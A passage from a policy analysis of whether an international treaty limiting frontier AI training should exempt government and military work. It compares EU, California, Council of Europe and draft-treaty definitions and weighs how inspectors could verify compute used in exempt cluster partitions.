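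Treaty drafters would have to change the part of this definition that depends on placing a model on the market. A ministry that trained a model for its own secret use might never do so, although the Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market, such as those that affect people's rights. A limit on training also has to apply before there is anything to sell. The Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle is more useful here. The lifecycle starts with the large initial training run, and any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model.

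### California's "frontier developer"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that year, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can therefore have duties as soon as training starts, even if it sells nothing. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

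California's frontier AI law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. That exception may be sensible in a state law, but a similar clause in a treaty would let any government release a developer from its treaty duties by signing a conflicting contract with it.

From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them. Outsiders often can't do this now, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

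Other American policymakers are choosing to regulate developers. By August 2026, three states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

### The Council of Europe's public and private actors

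As Marcu explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf". It applies more loosely to other companies. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the draft did not treat public and private actors equally.

In the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), acting on a public authority's behalf has a broad meaning that includes work the authority delegates to a company or directs it to do, such as activities "pursuant to a contract with a public authority". The report is a guide to interpreting the convention, but it is not binding.

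The convention does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026, the EU was still the only party to have ratified it. The Council of Europe requires at least three months to pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention can't take effect before February 2027.

Drafters should be careful about borrowing its categories for an exemption. In the convention, a broad definition of acting for the state brings more companies under its full obligations. In a treaty that exempted government training, the same definition would release more companies from the limit. (The convention and the EU's AI Act both exclude national security work as well, whoever carries it out.)

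### A company's base model and an agency's secret data

Suppose a company buys time on a public cluster like Oak Ridge's Lux to train a base model, the general model that others will later adapt. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the company trains it on 50 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a realistic speed, the training would use roughly seven months of the hours that Lux sells to partners.

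Suppose a company rents computer time from a public laboratory to train a model. The company is the training organization because it chooses the data and the design and can stop the run. The laboratory hasn't asked for the model or told the company how to train it, so the company isn't acting for the state. A treaty should say explicitly that a customer like this isn't acting for the state. Otherwise, a developer could use a government contract to claim an exemption, even if the contract was only for renting the machine.

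An intelligence agency then copies the finished model into a classified region, and its own staff fine-tune it on secret reports. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, as in the earlier example, which is one five-thousandth of the compute used for the base model. The agency decides to do the fine-tuning and directs it, so the agency is now the training organization.

Existing laws would probably give the agency no duties as a developer, even without their exceptions for government work. The Commission normally treats an organization that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 10²⁵ FLOP. California's definition depends on how much compute the developer itself has used, and even the base model falls below the state's threshold.

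If the treaty limits only the amount of training, ignoring such a small addition does little harm. But the model might learn something dangerous from the secret data, such as details of a weapon design, and nobody would have to report it.

The one-third test may matter more as developers use more compute after the initial training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that this later training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. If the agency spent 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on further training, it would pass the one-third mark and need the exemption, and other states would have a much stronger reason to object to it.

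The training organization is harder to identify if the agency hires the company to do the fine-tuning, an arrangement the Pentagon has discussed with AI developers. The agency supplies the data, sets the goals and keeps the new parameters, while the company's engineers write the code and run the job. Under the Commission's approach, the agency would probably be responsible, because the company is working on the agency's behalf. The Commission also gives weight to who controls the parameters, which in a classified region would normally be the agency.

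The company would count as acting for the state while it does the contracted work. The convention's explanatory report supports that reading, and the customary law of state responsibility leads to a similar result, since a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. But this applies only to the contracted work, so the earlier base model doesn't become a government project.

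| Step | Who decides and directs | Training organization | Under a carve-out for government training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company trains the base model on a public cluster | Company | Company | Covered |
| Agency's staff fine-tune a copy on secret data | Agency | Agency | Exempt |
| Company fine-tunes a copy on the agency's orders | Agency decides; company's engineers do the work | Agency | Exempt for this job only |
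| Company fine-tunes a version it hopes to sell to agencies | Company | Company | Covered |

A government could try to stretch the exemption by ordering the base model as well. A ministry might sign a contract for a "national security model" but let the developer make every design decision and sell a commercial version. To prevent this, the treaty could require the ministry to direct the training and withdraw the exemption if the developer later used the model commercially.

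But withdrawing the exemption after training would be too late. The convention does something similar for research, which is mostly exempt until someone makes the resulting system available for use. The system should then comply, including in how its makers designed and developed it. A company can write missing documentation later, but it can't undo a training run that exceeded a limit. A treaty would do better to exempt the run only if the company gave up commercial rights to the model before training began.

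### Joint projects

A national laboratory, a chipmaker and a university might train a model together on a cluster such as Argonne's Solstice. The Commission decides case by case who counts as the provider in a consortium, usually choosing the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. That works reasonably well with one regulator. Under a treaty, the partners could come from three countries, and each government might say that another country's partner was in charge. The partners could also name the laboratory as coordinator to claim the exemption, while the chipmaker's engineers made the real decisions.

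A treaty could require the partners to name a lead organization before training started. The lead would declare the planned compute, keep a combined record of the work and answer questions from the treaty body. All the partners would be responsible if the lead's declaration was false. Each partner's home state would be responsible for that partner, so no state could pass all the blame to the others.

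The treaty could exempt a joint training run only if every partner with a say in the training was a government body. A company then couldn't gain an exemption by adding a ministry to a commercial project. Drafters would need to limit collective responsibility to partners that could change the training plan or that held the model's parameters. Otherwise, a university that had contributed one dataset might be liable for a run it couldn't control.

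Letting coverage follow the organization that trains the model is a good way to find someone to hold responsible. It is less useful for deciding who deserves an exemption, because the partners could rewrite their joint project as a government contract. The ministry would become the customer and the company its contractor, even if the company still made all the important choices. To discover this, the treaty body would need meeting records, drafts of the training plan or evidence of who could access the model's parameters, all of which the partners would hold.

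### Training spread over several clusters

Suppose a developer splits a training run across three clusters in different countries, performing 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on each. A ministry owns one cluster, a cloud company another and an investment fund the third. Each cluster's share is below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Under a training-organization rule, the developer would have to declare the total, and its home state would be responsible for making it do so. An owner rule might exempt the one-third of the run performed on the ministry's chips. Under an operator rule, three companies or agencies would each report a run below the threshold.

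The developer could still leave out one cluster, report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and appear to be within the limit. Only the operators' records could reveal the rest of the computation, so the training-organization rule works much better when operators also have duties.

Exempt customers would be harder to check. If the research agency in the invented cluster on ministry land rented another 4,000 chips, the exempt partition would grow from 6,000 to 10,000 without any physical change to the cluster. An operator could also tell inspectors that a suspicious job belonged to the agency, and they might have no way to verify this.

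The rule can also fail when a training run passes from one organization to another. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hand it to a sister company, which adds another 9 × 10²⁴. California's law combines affiliates' revenue but has no provision for combining their computing. A treaty could include such a provision, using the tests of common control that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

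Unrelated organizations would need another solution. The treaty could attach the running total to the model's parameters, so that anyone who continued the training would start from the compute already used. But then anyone who made a tiny change to a large open-weight model would be over the threshold. The Commission's one-third test avoids this, but drafters would have to apply it to all the compute added since the original run. If they applied it to each step separately, three organizations could each add 30 percent to the model they received and together more than double its training compute (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), without any of them exceeding one third. To cover such cases, the treaty would have to follow the training run as it passed from one organization to the next.

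## The case for covering every large cluster and training run, whoever holds it

A rule based only on the size of the cluster and the training run can still cover a run that moves from one organization to another, without anyone having to decide what kind of organization each one is.

The argument for covering every large cluster and training run is that the danger comes from the computation, whoever runs it. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that its developers can't control, it will do so as readily in a defense laboratory as in a company's data center. Soldiers may guard the model's parameters better than a start-up would, but a government may also be quicker to connect the model to weapons, and outsiders would hear less about its mistakes.

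The rule also removes the incentive to rearrange contracts to avoid coverage. A ministry that buys chips and leases them back, or a developer that becomes a government contractor, would gain nothing because the number of chips and computing operations stays the same.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart add that some large runs may eventually be safe, and they expect limits on run size to make only a marginal difference to safety. These are good reasons to revise the threshold or add other tests, but not to exempt governments, since a small dangerous model is no safer when a government holds it.

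### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft superintelligence agreement of November 2025 applies this rule in detail. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters say they aren't policymakers and that many of their numbers are best guesses.

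Both texts start by defining a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would every AI supercomputer.

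Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters within its jurisdiction and place them in declared, monitored facilities. Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

The limits on training are strict:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Rule | Example from earlier sections |
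|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of secret reports, 6 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance and get approval | Poro, about 2 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Solar Open, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The ban on post-training starts at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Post-training covers training after a model's initial run and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

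The ban on new training runs starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold. The drafters set it low because better algorithms could let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

The cluster limit helps enforce the run limits. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore carry out a run that should have been reported, but a banned run would be impractical.

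Each state would promise not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The same limits would therefore apply to ministries and companies. Claiming good intentions wouldn't excuse a violation, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

The draft doesn't specify whether successive rounds of post-training count together when a model changes hands. If they don't, ten organizations could each add 9 × 10²² FLOP to an old model, for a total of 9 × 10²³, without any of them exceeding the 10²³ threshold. Each round would need approval, so inspectors could refuse it, but requiring a running total for each model would remove the ambiguity.

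### Lighter inspection for secret sites, but no exemption

No article in the November text exempts government, military or intelligence work from the training limits. The closest provision to an exemption lets the treaty body adapt its checks to a site's importance for national security. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The commentary acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but says someone must still verify that their data centers aren't doing dangerous AI work. It also warns that different treatment could hurt the agreement if states thought it unfair.

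This provision would help an agency that uses its chips for simulations or for running finished models, but would do much less for one that trains models. If the agency in the earlier example fine-tuned its model on 20 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the job would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and need approval. The agency would have to hand over its training code, give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the secret data, and then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An official from either country could thus block a training run by the other's military.

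The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology if the head of the treaty body considers them safe, but a state could not grant itself one. A military logistics model might qualify if it were judged harmless. But governments usually want security exceptions for work they consider important, and importance alone would not be enough under the draft.

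The two versions differ on several points that matter for secret work:

| | November 2025 agreement | If Anyone Builds It version |
|---|---|---|
| Final say | United States and China, each with a veto | A 15-member council, usually by majority |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period |
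| Who learns about declared runs | The treaty body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Exceptions for safe activities | The treaty body grants them, subject to either country's veto | The council grants them by a two-thirds vote |

A government with secrets would probably prefer the second version, since its rivals wouldn't automatically learn about its training. But those rivals would have to take the agency's word that the training was allowed.

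The versions also say nearly opposite things about military status. The November commentary suggests that other agreements might prefer "to treat AI data centers as military facilities", while the commentary from If Anyone Builds It suggests that they might prefer to "proscribe" (forbid) such treatment. Both give the same reason, that data centers could pose grave security threats. That reason fits the November wording better, so "proscribe" may be a slip for "prescribe".

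Neither sentence is part of the proposed rules, and both come from a discussion of whether to keep data centers away from cities. Drafters should still be careful, because a treaty that exempted military facilities and also classed data centers as military facilities would exempt every cluster it was meant to cover.

### Why governments would ask for more

Many governments would expect a broader exception, because their own AI laws usually contain one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that defense and security exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the places it studied. Security agencies often work under unpublished rules instead, which outsiders can't distinguish from having no rules. Having such an exclusion in domestic law doesn't prove that a state would insist on the same one in an arms control treaty.

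Governments have also declined much weaker commitments on military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, although the United States had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits. The declaration encouraged states to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security".

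The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", Dawn reported. Governments see the need for responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both cooperated.

His remark helps explain why a state would want an exception for military training, but it also supports a treaty without one. The usual way out of such a dilemma is a mutual limit that each side can check, and an exception for military training would leave the two rivals in the same position as before.

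Rivals have accepted such limits on purely military programs. Under the INF treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's missile sites. Those treaties covered weapons, so they could hardly have included a general military exception. An AI treaty would mainly cover civilian technology, so a government could more easily ask to exclude its military work.

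Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they greatly feared nuclear war. If governments came to fear AI as much, they would care less about protecting their sovereignty. But the precedent is weaker for the most powerful states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's compulsory inspections apply to members without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons programs closed to inspectors.

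Many treaties protect sovereignty by letting a state withdraw, and a drafter could offer that right instead of a security exception. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data center. The November draft requires 12 months. It would also make a departing state give up its covered clusters or permanently disable them, so the right would be of little use to a defense ministry.

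### Exceptions that depend on use

A security exception can depend on what a cluster is used for, regardless of who owns it or trains on it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, exempts state aircraft, which it defines as aircraft used in military, customs or police services. A private airliner can therefore count as a state aircraft when it carries troops under charter, and a state-owned airliner carrying tourists is a civil aircraft.

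In return for their exemption, state aircraft need special permission to fly over another country or land there. An AI treaty could place a similar restriction on exempt clusters. For example, a state that declared a cluster exempt might lose the right to buy more chips for it from other members.

The exemption in *Article 2* of the EU AI Act also depends on use. It excludes AI systems to the extent that someone sells, deploys or uses them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor's targeting software can therefore fall outside the Act, but the Act applies if the contractor sells the same software to both the army and the police.

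The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, covers cases where a system's use changes. Anyone who uses a military system for civilian purposes or law enforcement, even temporarily, must make sure it complies with the Act. An army can adopt a civilian product without bringing its own use under the Act.

But it can be hard to say what counts as national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that the EU's top court separates national security from ordinary public security by how serious and immediate the threat is. A company can't easily apply that test while it is still building a product. Critics fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover areas such as border control.

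The user's identity may still matter. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception to EU law covers only purely governmental activity that involves no private companies. Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's broader exclusion may conflict with that ruling.

The Council of Europe's AI convention also bases its security exclusion on the activity, but its wording is broader than the EU's. The exclusion applies to activities throughout a system's life, including development, and an activity only has to relate to national security, not serve it exclusively. If a training treaty used similar wording, a government could claim an exception for almost any frontier model, since nearly all of them have some use in intelligence or cyber defense.

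### Judging the use of a model before it exists

A training run is harder to classify as military or civilian than an aircraft, because it produces a file of parameters that people can copy and use for both kinds of work at the same time. An aircraft can fly soldiers one day and tourists the next, but officials can usually find out what it is doing from its crew, cargo and flight plan.

Military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart when models are narrow. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper on the dual use of foundation models, notes that military and commercial drones use different models from those of frontier AI companies. If a ministry trained a small model only on radar recordings, inspectors could probably recognize its purpose from the data. In scientific, engineering and military research, however, civilian and military models are likely to be similar.

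The paper concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on increasingly general models. That may be right if the aim is to control how armies use AI. But a treaty that limited only weapons platforms would not restrict training, so it wouldn't address the fear that the model itself could be dangerous.

If a ministry trained a general model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its intelligence analysts, most of the training data would be ordinary text and code. Inspectors could read all of it and find little to distinguish the model from a commercial assistant, and at that stage there may be no difference. GPT-4 and Claude both began as commercial models before companies put them on classified systems.

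The ministry would therefore be predicting its own conduct in its declaration. Even a sincere prediction could turn out wrong, because a later government could release the model or sell it to companies.

EU law largely avoids this problem. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, although developers of very large models must give early notice. Its military exclusion refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them.

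An earlier draft of the Act referred to systems "developed exclusively for military purposes". ECNL (2022), a civil society group, objected that this left private developers unsure whether the exemption included systems they built on their own initiative, hoping to sell them to governments. The final article instead refers to marketing, deployment and use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* still describes the exemption as one for systems "exclusively designed" for military, defense or security purposes, which is a different test from the one in the article.

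Treaty drafters need a test that works before training starts. The final EU exclusion doesn't contain one, so they can't simply copy it.

### Narrow exceptions or none

Supporters of an exception can reply that it could be narrow and declared in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and allows limited exemptions, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. One exemption lets each state keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment, as long as it declares them and accepts inspection. An AI treaty could similarly allow each state one declared cluster for secret work.

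This would be harder with chips because computing doesn't use them up. A single H100 running near its peak performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. To keep an exempt cluster below 10²⁴ FLOP a year through its size alone, a treaty would have to limit it to about 32 H100s, worth roughly $1 million. A cluster of 1,000 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, and one of 50,000 would pass it in under six hours. A useful exemption would therefore have to cap the computation itself, and somebody would have to check that the cluster stayed under the cap.

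An exception could instead reduce what a state has to reveal. An agency could declare the number of operations in a secret run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but keep its data and code to itself. The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would still apply to everyone. Governments would find this much easier to accept than letting a rival's inspectors read secret files. But outsiders could not tell whether the agency was using a much more efficient algorithm or teaching the model to design weapons.

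Opponents of any exception reply that an exempt project would attract the work the treaty was meant to stop, because it would be the only place developers could legally train a frontier model.

A fixed allowance would also permit more capable AI over time. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in two years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to reach a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms to slow this down, but that restriction would be hardest to enforce in secret projects.

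Much of the disagreement depends on how the risk grows. The drafters think that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, a treaty that stops 19 of 20 dangerous projects could still fail completely. If the danger rises gradually with the number and size of projects, a treaty that exempts a few of them could still prevent much harm.

Supporters of narrow exceptions also argue that exceptions would encourage governments to be honest about their clusters. Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A government that wanted secret AI but had no legal way to pursue it might sign the treaty and hide a cluster. Under a declared exception, its rivals would at least know where the cluster was and how many chips it had. But a government could also use its declared cluster as cover for a hidden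 one.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how an exception can weaken a treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, an omission that If Anyone Builds It attributes to the difficulty of detecting underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined and moved their testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests for more than 25 years.

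A broad military exception to an AI treaty could have a similar result. It might slow the commercial race and keep many companies from obtaining dangerous models, while the governments with the most chips kept training. Refusing every exception would avoid that outcome but might mean having no treaty. The November draft's commentary acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. It suggests starting with declarations and information sharing, and adding limits as trust and concern grow.

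Exempting the agency only from disclosure seems the better option, since it would protect secret data and keep the ban on the largest runs. Its value would depend on whether other states could confirm the size of a run without seeing what the agency was training.

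## Whether inspectors can check a cluster that also holds secret work

A treaty can limit the size of a secret training run while keeping its content hidden only if other states can measure a run they aren't allowed to look at. Supporters and opponents of carve-outs disagree about whether states can do this, which is the main factual dispute between them. The answer depends heavily on the size of the hidden part of the cluster.

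### What an exempt partition could train

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a treaty exempts 20% of it for secret government work. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, and a well-run training job might run it at 40% of that.

- Exempt chips: 100,000 × 0.20 = 20,000
- Speed of each chip: 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second
- Speed of the partition: 20,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ = 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
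- Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (7.92 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 126,000 seconds, or about 35 hours
- Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.92 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The partition could pass the draft superintelligence agreement's ban in a day and a half and the EU's threshold in about 15 days.

At peak speed, about 32 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. At 40% of peak speed, these are the largest partitions that could not reach each threshold in that time:

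| Threshold (FLOP) | Largest exempt partition | Share of the 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 chips | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ | 800 chips | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 chips | 8% |

If the agency's engineers reached 60% of peak speed, these numbers would fall by a third. A government could also train for longer than a year. Still, the table suggests some of the disagreement about carve-outs is about thresholds. A partition of 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which a treaty might tolerate, but only six days to reach 10²⁴.

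### Checking the declared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors have to confirm four things: that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so making the other three stronger doesn't help much. An exempt partition leaves a permanent gap in the third check, because nobody has to declare the work done there.

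With existing technology, inspectors can count chips against a register and use cameras to detect any that are moved. The agency using an exempt partition might let them count its chips by walking past the racks with the screens off. If the agency refused, inspectors could watch the doors for chips going in or out, but they would have to trust the agency's figure for how many were there at the start. A room declared at 20,000 chips might hold 30,000, which would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 97 days instead of 146. The room's floor space and power supply would give inspectors only a rough upper limit on the number of chips.

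Inspectors also cannot tell from a correct chip count how the chips are used. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips logged their activity.

**Compute accounting** uses such logs to show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run. Over 30 days, the cluster has 72 million chip-hours. If 20% of them are exempt, 14.4 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Even if all the other chip-hours were fully accounted for, there would still be room for twenty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

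Inspectors won't be able to account perfectly for the rest of the cluster's work either. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A data center might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors have to allow for such differences, and a cheat can hide work within that allowance. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the work on the 80,000 covered chips, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 4,000 chips, in addition to the 20,000 exempt ones.

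**Re-running samples** of the training tests whether the declarations are true. Inspectors pick two consecutive saved copies of a model's parameters at random and repeat the training between them, using the declared data and code. If the result roughly matches the second copy, the declaration was probably honest for that stretch. This takes far less computing power than the original run.

The developer won't want to hand its parameters and code to a rival, so the work has to be re-run in a facility that both sides trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected side controls the building's communications and searches people as they leave, so that the inspectors learn little more than the verdict.

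A state could try to forge the record. It might write "training" code that copies finished parameters from a data file, or join the records of two real runs, leaving one false transition that a random sample would probably miss. Researchers have proposed defenses, such as making the developer start from verifiably random parameters and checking each saved model for memorization of its most recent training data. They have tested these defenses in only a few experiments.

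Inspectors cannot repeat a declared run from an exempt partition, because it has none. Work in the partition can also affect the covered side. If a company started a covered run from parameters trained in the partition, the random-start check should catch it. But the company could instead use the secret model to write training text for the covered one, and the product of months of undeclared computing would then reach the covered side as an ordinary-looking dataset. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could prove where artificial data came from by handing over the program that generated it. An intelligence agency would probably refuse to hand over a secret model, so the treaty would have to bar covered runs from using the partition's output.

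**Power meters** are a poor guide to the amount of computation, for inspectors as well as operators. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the partition would draw about 26. But according to Baker and colleagues, a chip may be doing anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of the operations it can perform.

Inspectors could learn more from the pattern of power use. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, thousands of chips paused and restarted together, and the data center's power use swung by tens of megawatts. Inspectors could look for such swings, but an engineer could easily smooth them out.

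If the exempt and covered chips shared a power supply, inspectors would have to subtract the exempt chips' unknown power use from every reading. Separate meters would solve that problem, but they would also show a rival when the agency was busy.

**Network taps**, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, can reveal much more. The most thorough kind would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips, and encrypted traffic can't be read without the key. An agency would be very unlikely to allow taps inside its partition. It might accept them at the boundary, where inspectors could confirm that no fast connection lets the exempt and covered chips work on the same training run.

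**Interviews and whistleblower programs** could start soonest. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, and keeping that many people quiet is hard. But a secret project could rely on a smaller group whose members would face prison for talking. A treaty could require governments to let these staff answer one narrow question, whether a run above the limit had taken place, but officials willing to break the treaty might also be willing to threaten the staff.

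Combining several checks usually makes cheating much harder. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating one check and a 5% chance of defeating another, so the chance of defeating both is 1% if the checks are independent. In an exempt partition, they aren't independent, because the same clause rules out most of them.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 ratings give some idea of how long each measure would take to design and put in place:

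| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monitoring of data center gates and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
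| Keeping AI chips away from sensitive military facilities | High | 1–2 years |
| Keeping AI chips away from other computers | High | 1–2 years |

"Medium" means that the measure needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. These ratings have the same low confidence and optimistic assumptions as the chip registry's rating. The rating for compute accounting looks especially optimistic, because the accounting would rely partly on re-running samples in a trusted data center, and both the re-running and the data center could take years longer to develop.

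Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a state could evade the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Some of the parts already exist. NVIDIA's H100 has a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

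A pilot between willing partners is a much easier test than an attack by a government that physically controls the chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If existing AI chips turned out to be too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues don't think states could verify data center rules today. They are more hopeful about what could be done with five years of serious effort, but that forecast relies on a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. Each state's own data centers would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from the data and code they used that reveal neither. The state would later supply the data itself to the neutral center, whose computers would check that it matched the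 commitments and then test whether the work had complied with the treaty. The commitments could come from confidential computing on the chips or from new network equipment.

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They propose testing secret work under strong protection rather than exempting it. Their favorable conclusion therefore can't support a treaty that exempts part of a cluster, because that part would produce no commitments and send nothing to the neutral center.

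Their plan also has to keep secrets better than any existing system has been shown to. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) considers a cluster that serves commercial, intelligence and military users. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor could then work out how quickly the state can mobilize computing power and which sites support national security work.

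Even a series of bare totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the totals and analyze them later with better AI. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. In August 2026, Daley still considered it "conjecture" that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

### Limiting the partition from outside

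The most promising way to restrict an exempt partition without showing inspectors what it computes is to limit the connections between its chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, while a finished model can run on a few dozen. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras to make sure nobody changes them.

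A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 228 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶. An agency that mainly ran finished models, as most publicly known classified projects do, might lose very little. But the partition's 20,000 chips would make up 156 such groups, so the bandwidth limit would have to allow enough traffic for questions and answers but too little for the groups to train a model together. The range of limits that meets both conditions may shrink, because researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

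An operating license would let a chip run only until it had used up an allowance of operations or time. The agency could deliver each new license on a physical drive so that the partition stayed offline. Scher and Thiergart think that licenses on current chips would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attack, though cameras and seals might help. The allowance could also be used for training. An allowance large enough to keep 20,000 chips busy answering questions with finished models for a month would also be large enough to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

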